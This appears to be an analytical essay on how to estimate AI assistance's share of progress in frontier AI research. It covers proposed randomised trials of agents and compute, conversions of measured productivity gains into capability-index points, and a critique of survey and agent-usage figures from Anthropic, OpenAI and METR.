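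No published trial appears to have randomised AI access among people doing frontier AI research.

### Varying staff and compute

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that further statistical analysis of existing data would add little and that experiments were the best next step. They suggested randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each researcher discovers. A second group of experiments would test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would measure how much progress comes from better data, because improvements in data may be harder to speed up with AI labour.

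Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising staff as well as compute, to improve the inconclusive estimates of how readily one can replace the other. They concede that such a trial would be expensive, because a laboratory would have to move people between projects. Randomising the number of AI agents instead would be cheaper, since a laboratory can double it in a minute and halve it again the next day.

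Substituting agents for people in a trial works only if agents do the same kind of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers who wrote the original human papers reviewed the papers that agents produced, and a laboratory could check its own agents' work similarly. If the agents' research differed from people's, a trial with AI labour would measure how well agents replace compute, but not how well people replace it. The measure for agents is more useful for estimating AI's share.

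The cheapest option would be the proposed survey asking managers how much progress would increase with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either input multiplies progress by the same factor whether or not the other has doubled, the elasticity of substitution is 1, and the factor for doubling both is the product of the two separate factors. If the factor for doubling both is larger than that product, the inputs are complements.

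Suppose a manager guesses 20% more progress from the researchers alone, 25% from the compute alone and 60% from both. Multiplying the first two gives 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, less than the 1.6 guessed for both, and the CES function fits these answers with an elasticity of about 0.56. If the manager had guessed 50% for both, the elasticity would be exactly 1. Changing one guess by ten percentage points is therefore enough to change the result from a serious compute bottleneck to a mild one. METR's developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own finished work by 39 points, so managers' guesses about teams they have never had deserve little weight.

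### AI access crossed with compute

A two-by-two design varies both AI access and compute. The laboratory randomly assigns similar teams to four groups, with or without AI agents and with a normal or doubled compute budget. Each team spends eight weeks trying to reduce the compute needed to train a small model to a fixed score. The teams with agents should all use the same model and tools, and the people checking the results shouldn't know which group produced them. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets similar conditions for comparing AI agents on different budgets.

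These invented results give the average rise in algorithmic efficiency per team:

| | Normal compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10% | 14% |
| Agents | 13% | 21% |

Comparing the two rows within a column measures the effect of AI, which is 3 points on the normal budget and 7 on the doubled one. Comparing the columns within a row measures the effect of compute, which is 4 points without agents and 8 with them. The interaction is the difference between AI's two effects, 7 − 3 = 4 points, and a team gains it only with both AI and the extra compute. AI's average effect, which is also its Shapley average, is 5 points. A laboratory's ordinary records contain only the 10 and the 21, and the experiment supplies the other two figures.

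The interaction is also evidence on how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. Agents raise output by 30% on the normal budget and 50% on the doubled one, so extra labour raises output more when compute is plentiful. If efficiency gains are proportional to research effort, the CES function reproduces this table almost exactly with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a weight of 0.6 on compute, and agents that multiply a team's labour by 2.4. At an elasticity of 2.58, agents that added the same 30% on the normal budget would add only 23% on the doubled one.

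Detecting an interaction takes far more teams than detecting an average effect. If results typically differ between teams by a factor of about 1.6 for other reasons, about 36 teams would put AI's average effect two standard errors from zero, but the interaction would need about 780. With an elasticity of 0.5, 84 teams would be enough if the high-compute teams got ten times as much compute as the others instead of twice as much. The 84 teams would also use less than half as much compute in total as the 780.

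### From a team to a laboratory

Even 84 teams of four would occupy 336 researchers for two months. Withholding agents from some teams would also reduce their output, which would hurt a laboratory competing with rivals. In the invented results, teams without agents produce 23% less than they could with them on the normal budget, and a third less on the doubled budget.

A trial that uses only AI labour avoids most of this. In *TasteVal*, an AI researcher plans experiments for a separate coding agent, with a compute budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip and a time limit of 120 hours. If 42 such runs had that compute budget and another 42 had ten times the chip time, spread over several chips, they would use about 18,500 chip-hours in total. DeepSeek reported using 150 times as many to train V3. Running the trial with few and with many agents at each compute budget would fill all four cells, though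 with "few agents" in place of "no agents".

A laboratory could publish the percentages without revealing its methods or the size of its budget, so secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The laboratory might still publish only the results it likes, but registering the design with an outside evaluator before random assignment would make that harder.

An eight-week trial favours quick improvements over projects that take a year, and it may end before any harms appear. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), for instance, finds that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding, and a team might not notice the harm until something breaks. In a longer trial, though, the laboratory would want to replace the agents with a better model halfway through.

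Teams also share findings, so those without agents can still benefit from other teams' agents. If one of the 10 points gained without agents came from copying a team that had them, agents raised the gain from 9 points to 13, an increase of 44% rather than 30%. The laboratory could assign whole departments instead of teams, or stop the two groups from sharing findings until the trial ends. But there are few departments to compare, and withholding findings slows the research. Fixed compute budgets at least stop teams with agents from taking chips from the others.

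Findings don't simply add up across a laboratory either, because agents built on the same model may lead different teams to the same idea. If agents raise each team's findings by 30%, but the share that duplicates another team's work goes from 10% to 20%, the laboratory's distinct findings rise by only 16%. At the usual rate of 6.5 points per log unit and a return to research of 1, a 16% rise eventually adds about 0.9 ECI points, compared with 1.7 for a 30% rise.

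Some of those findings will then fail in a large model. Ho and Whitfill describe scaling experiments meant to catch these failures, but point out that testing a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Few organisations have the compute for even one such test, and none could run one for every finding.

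## Estimates built up from measured productivity gains

A laboratory can measure, at little expense, how much faster its staff finish particular tasks with AI, and an analyst can then calculate how much progress that speedup should have produced. This method avoids rerunning years of research without AI, which no laboratory will do, and it doesn't require a comparison group of laboratories or a long record of inputs. But it requires an assumption at every step between a finished task and a better model, and skipping a step can change the estimate severalfold.

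### From coding speed to index points

Suppose agents make coding four times as fast, and coding took half of a researcher's working time before the agents arrived. The conversion has four steps:

1. Find the gain in labour. An eight-hour day's work now takes five hours, four for everything else and one for coding. Each researcher gets through 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as much.
2. Allow for compute. Research also needs experiments, and the number of chips hasn't changed. With the earlier weight of 0.4 on labour and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research effort rises to 1.6^0.4, or 1.21 times its old level.
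3. Convert effort into better methods. With a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually ends up 21% higher than it would have been.
4. Convert efficiency into capability. At 6.5 index points per log unit, 21% is worth 1.2 points.

A fourfold gain on coding works out to a 21% gain in total research effort, or 1.2 ECI points. Treating it as a fourfold gain in total research effort would have given 9 points, more than half of the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

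The first step follows a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

gain in labour = 1 ÷ [(1 − share of time affected) + share of time affected ÷ uplift]

| Share of time that coding took | Gain in labour | Gain in research effort | Eventual rise in the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.23× | 1.09× | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.6× | 1.21× | 1.2 points |
| 75% | 2.29× | 1.39× | 2.1 points |
| 100% | 4× | 1.74× | 3.6 points |

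The share of time spent on coding must come from before researchers used agents. Suppose a researcher now spends half their hours on coding, with an agent that makes it four times as fast. Without the agent, each hour of today's work would take two and a half hours, so the gain in labour is 2.5. Treating today's half as the share from before agents would give 1.6 instead. Surveys of how people spend their time now can easily lead to this mistake.

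The second step also ignores the chips that agents run on, which could have run experiments instead. If agents take 5% of a fixed supply of research chips, the gain in research effort falls from 21% to about 17%.

The formula may also understate what AI does, because it assumes that every task except coding takes as long as before. Anthropic has tested one of the other tasks, deciding what to try next. It deliberately selected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's step to the researcher's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' step only about 20% of the time. AI can therefore already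 prevent some wasted experiments, but it would be a mistake to enter a large uplift for research judgement.

### Why the threshold is 15%

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues reverse the conversion and estimate how much each index point would have to raise research effort for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration.

If a new model scores one index point higher and raises its developer's research effort by 15%, then at a return to research of 1, the extra effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 15%. At 6.5 index points per log unit of efficiency, that adds about one more point without additional people or chips. If each point raised effort by more than about 15%, it would add more than one further point.

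Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this test, Anthropic's research would have had to become 15% more productive when staff switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

The 9% comes from a March 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Starting from roughly no uplift at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 9% rise per point compounds to a factor of four over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a factor of nearly 12.

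Staff answered a question about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points in this calculation measure the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. The figure would be 12% per point if Mythos Preview was 12 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7% if it was 20 points above.

### Why fourfold is probably too high

Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than respondents reported, because many may not have thought hard about the question and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how fast AI had made them by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, since people may judge large effects more accurately than small ones.

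The larger problem is that a gain in output per worker isn't an equal gain in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in research tends to be smaller than the gain on people's tasks, because labour is only part of what research needs. Their 9% omits this correction, so it is on the high side. The next table applies the correction, with the same weight of 0.4 on labour. It also includes METR's May 2026 survey, in which technical workers put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. The last column multiplies the rise per point, in logarithms, by 6.5, and acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1.

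| Assumption about the 16 points | Gain in research effort | Rise per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, with no correction | 4× | 9% | 0.56 |
| Fourfold, corrected for overestimation | 2.7× | 6% | 0.40 |
| Fourfold, weighted for labour | 1.74× | 3.5% | 0.23 |
| METR's 1.4 to 2 times, weighted for labour | 1.14–1.32× | 0.8–1.7% | 0.05–0.11 |

Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. For the period they studied, the estimate seems too high, because each correction in the table moves it further below the threshold.

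An average over 16 points is less informative about the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Staff surveys fit that view, with Anthropic employees reporting a fourfold gain in March 2026 and a 12-fold gain with the best internal model in October. If the best model improved by about 8 points in those seven months, the industry's usual pace, reported productivity rose by 14% per point, just short of 15%. Weighting for labour reduces this to 5.5%. The two surveys covered different people and different models, and METR gave the October answers very little weight, so I trust the upward direction more than either percentage.

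### Agents that take the easy improvements first

The conversion assumes that a given uplift keeps adding to progress at the same rate. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that this does not hold for autonomous agents. They compare research to a tree from which people can pick every apple but agents can pick only the lower ones. Agents pick quickly and cheaply until there are no apples left within their reach.

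In their equation, λ is the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach:

share left to find = λ × e^(−people's search − agents' search) + (1 − λ) × e^(−people's search)

Each search term is the money spent multiplied by the rate at which it finds improvements. Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements and agents can find 40 of them. People have already found half of each kind, which leaves 20 that agents can find and 30 that they can't. The laboratory runs its agents until they have found all 20, which raises the total found from 50 to 70. Further runs find nothing. People then find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per dollar as before, so the agents have moved the laboratory forward once without changing its later rate of progress.

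A better model can make harder improvements, so the next release brings another jump. Since developers release models every few months, a series of jumps might look like a steady acceleration. The acceleration would last only as long as each new model could make improvements that the last one couldn't.

Some evidence fits this picture. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. In a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Two improvements contributed by AI saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people devised, saved 21%. Both examples predate the models of late 2026, and agents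 have probably become more capable since.

Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate the value of an agent's work on a well-studied algorithm, putting it at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another. Running the agent a second time adds less than the first run did. A productivity figure measured just after a model's release, when the easy improvements haven't been made yet, will therefore overstate what the same model adds later.

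AI's share in this model also depends heavily on the counterfactual. In the example, agents alone would have found 40 improvements and people alone 50, but together they found 70, because both would have found 20 of the same easy ones. The agents' share is 57% if the analyst counts the 40 they would have found alone, and 29% if the analyst counts only the 20 that would be missing without them.

The model leaves out the chips a laboratory needs to test ideas, and it includes agents only as separate workers, though they also speed up people's work. Cunningham and Shetty also note that each human discovery can create new easy improvements for agents to find. Agents may run out of these improvements sooner in some areas than in others. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have more trouble with pre-training, where testing an idea at full scale is slow and expensive, than with finding better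 ways to prompt a finished model.

### OpenAI's count of agent work

Some developers measure how much research they have handed to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had built an automated research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that, under human direction, can complete clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

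By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times human labour alone, and research effort would be about 76% higher. If an agent's day were worth a tenth as much, research effort would be only 11% higher. The count doesn't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also notes that it measures the work given to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

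Other figures in the post suggest that a day of agent work is worth a good deal less than a day of human work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. This measure is closer to research output than a count of agent hours is, and it rose along with use of the company's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says its available compute also grew significantly, so either compute or agents could explain the record. The company believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it doesn't say by how much, and it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its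 usage metrics.

The post does help estimate the cost share of research inference, which growth accounting lacks. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, so the average must be at least $940. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day in pay and stock, and staff make up 13 to 24% of research costs, as in two of the estimates for 2024, agents account for at least 3 to 5% of research costs. If their use is valued at what the chips cost to run, the share could be below 1%. The daily cost of a researcher and the use of 2024 staff shares are both guesses, but the result suggests that the 5% in the illustrative year was not absurd.

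### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has published an index of this kind too, and reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its AI research work. That figure isn't AI's share of progress, because Claude might lead the least important quarter of the work, or people might have done the same work a little more slowly without it. The 26% also leaves out projects that a person led with heavy help from Claude.

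Anthropic's safety policy comes closer to the causal question. It sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is crossed if AI doubles the pace of progress and the higher pace lasts. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model didn't cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, two months later, reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

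After METR's investigation in November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about the report as a reader, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. METR's central figures don't quite support that if the threshold is a strict doubling. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. With the same 80%, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it. METR's range for the total pace extends to 3 times the old one, so Cotra may still be right.

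The 80% figure is also less firm than the rest of METR's findings. METR presents it as a guess, writing "We guess that a majority (perhaps ≈80%)" of the acceleration is due to AI (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). METR ruled out training compute, which raises the probability of every other cause, not only AI assistance.

### Sceptics and forecasters

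Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which means its current strength is 0.1 to 0.2 in the terms used above. Cunningham and colleagues' uncorrected figures imply a strength of 0.56, which would need to be less than twice as strong. Weighting the fourfold gain for labour lowers their figure to 0.23 and closes most of the gap between the two estimates.

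Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report two months later weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic. His point about diminishing returns is better supported. Noahpinion describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more research money than the last.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a stronger effect. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research more and more. According to thezvi, METR's roughly twofold speed-up is several months ahead of that timeline. Reaching the forecast pace early doesn't confirm the scenario's account of the cause. The group's later model includes the research taste of both people and AI, meaning their ability to pick good experiments. Cunningham and Shetty doubt that this model can reproduce the jumps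 they describe, because it sums up the state of research in one number and can't record whether the easy improvements have already been made.

### Who measured what

| Estimate | Who measured it | Whether outsiders can check it | How it separates AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold output at Anthropic | 130 researchers, about themselves | No | Each person imagines working without AI |
| 1.4 to 2 times the value of work | Technical workers, in METR's survey | Only by running another survey | Each person imagines working without AI |
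| Claude leads 26% of research work | Anthropic | No | It doesn't |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | No | It doesn't |
| About 80% of Anthropic's acceleration | METR, with internal data | Only in part, because of redactions | Rules out training compute, then relies on judgement |
| Loop five to ten times too weak | Naam, with a model | Largely | Assumes how inputs turn into progress |

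None of these estimates identifies the share of progress due to AI assistance. METR comes closest because it examined an alternative cause and had data that could have shown it to be wrong. The surveys at least include a question about a counterfactual, but nobody can observe that counterfactual to check the answers.

The built-up method can still test METR's result. Suppose better methods normally supply 41% of capability growth, as in the illustrative year, and discovery speeds up in proportion to research effort. A fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by 74%, which adds 0.41 × 0.74, or about 0.3, to the pace of progress, compared with the 0.72 attributed to AI in METR's central figures. Even if labour replaces compute as easily as in Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, a fourfold gain adds only about 0.4.

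AI would have had to multiply research labour more than 12-fold, compared with the period before October 2025, to reach 0.72 at an elasticity of 1. Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold gain, but only at the end of the year METR studied, and compared with having no AI. If the pace was 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share comes to only 0.24, and a true fourfold gain would be more than enough to produce that.

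The central estimate can therefore be right only if AI also helps in ways that a count of faster work misses, such as choosing better experiments or getting more from each chip. If it doesn't, something else caused some of the progress that METR credits to AI. Better output data would help to show which is the case. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in late November of how well its models predict text after pre-training, and asked other developers to do the same. With such a record and the amount of compute used for each model, outsiders could estimate when methods began to improve faster. They could then compare that date with the growth in agent use, although chips for experiments were also increasing over the same months.
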